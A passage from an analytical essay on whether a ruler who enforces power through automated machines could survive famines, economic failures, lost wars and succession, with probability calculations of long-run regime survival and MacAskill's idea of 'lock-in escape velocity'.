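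Mao and Kim Jong Il survived famines even though they relied on human forces, so a partly automated regime that fed its essential staff probably would too. A wider economic collapse is more dangerous, because skilled workers can strike and the ruler may be unable to pay for imported parts. Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because many rely on economic growth for their legitimacy while AI makes more of their citizens redundant and disaffected. That matters as long as the ruler still needs some of those citizens.

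In a fully automated regime, a famine would not reduce the supply of anything the machines need, so the ruler could let it continue. A failure in the machines' own economy would be more dangerous to the regime. If a planning error closed its only chip plant, its fleet would shrink, as in the earlier example of 100,000 patrol machines. Enough machines would probably be left after two years to police a quiet country, but not after ten. The regime's survival would depend on whether machines could find and repair the fault in time without human engineers.

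The third blunder is a lost war that brings the enemy to the capital, as Amin's did in Uganda. Full automation would not remove this danger, but MacAskill suggests that it might disappear if defence became permanently much easier than attack. He notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but thinks that advanced technology could make such an advantage last.

Full automation might also prevent some defeats from leading to invasion. By the logic of Debs and Goemans's model, a ruler with nothing to fear at home could accept humiliating terms before the enemy reached his border, unless the enemy insisted on removing him. But he would also have less to lose by starting the war.

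### Small risks over a long time

A regime that is likely to survive any given year can still be unlikely to survive a century. If p is the yearly risk of collapse, the chance of lasting t years is

(1 − p)ᵗ.

| Yearly risk of collapse (%) | Chance of lasting 100 years (%) | Chance of lasting 1,000 years (%) | Years until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Under 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 61 | 0.7 | 138 |
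| 0.1 | 90 | 37 | 693 |

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that events in one year do not affect the risk in the next. It also assumes that an analyst knows the risk, which nobody does for a kind of regime that has never existed. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Using the average, 0.55 percent, would give the regime a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct figure is about 18 percent, because nearly all regimes that last that long had a low risk from the start. Uncertainty about the risk makes very long survival more likely than the average suggests.

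Succession concentrates the danger in a few years. If a regime has a 0.1 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 20 percent chance of ending at each change of ruler, three successions in a century reduce its chance of surviving that century from 90 to 46 percent. A ruler who never died would avoid this risk, but succession also corrects mistakes. Deng Xiaoping abandoned many of Mao's policies after Mao's death, while an immortal Mao could have gone on making the same mistakes.

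Each blunder affects how dangerous the next one is. Suppose a ruler makes five serious blunders in a century, and each has a 10 percent chance of ending the regime. The regime has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. If each blunder leaves the ruler more isolated, so that the danger rises from 10 to 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent, the chance of survival drops to 32 percent. If he learns from his blunders and the danger falls from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent, the chance of survival rises to 73 percent.

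MacAskill thinks a regime could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Its leaders secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Whether this works depends on how the risk of collapse changes from one period to the next. If the risk is 10 percent in every period, the regime has a 53 percent chance of surviving the first six, which add up to 630 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each period, the regime has an 81 percent chance of never falling. A ruler whose blunders make him more repressive and worse informed would face a rising risk instead.
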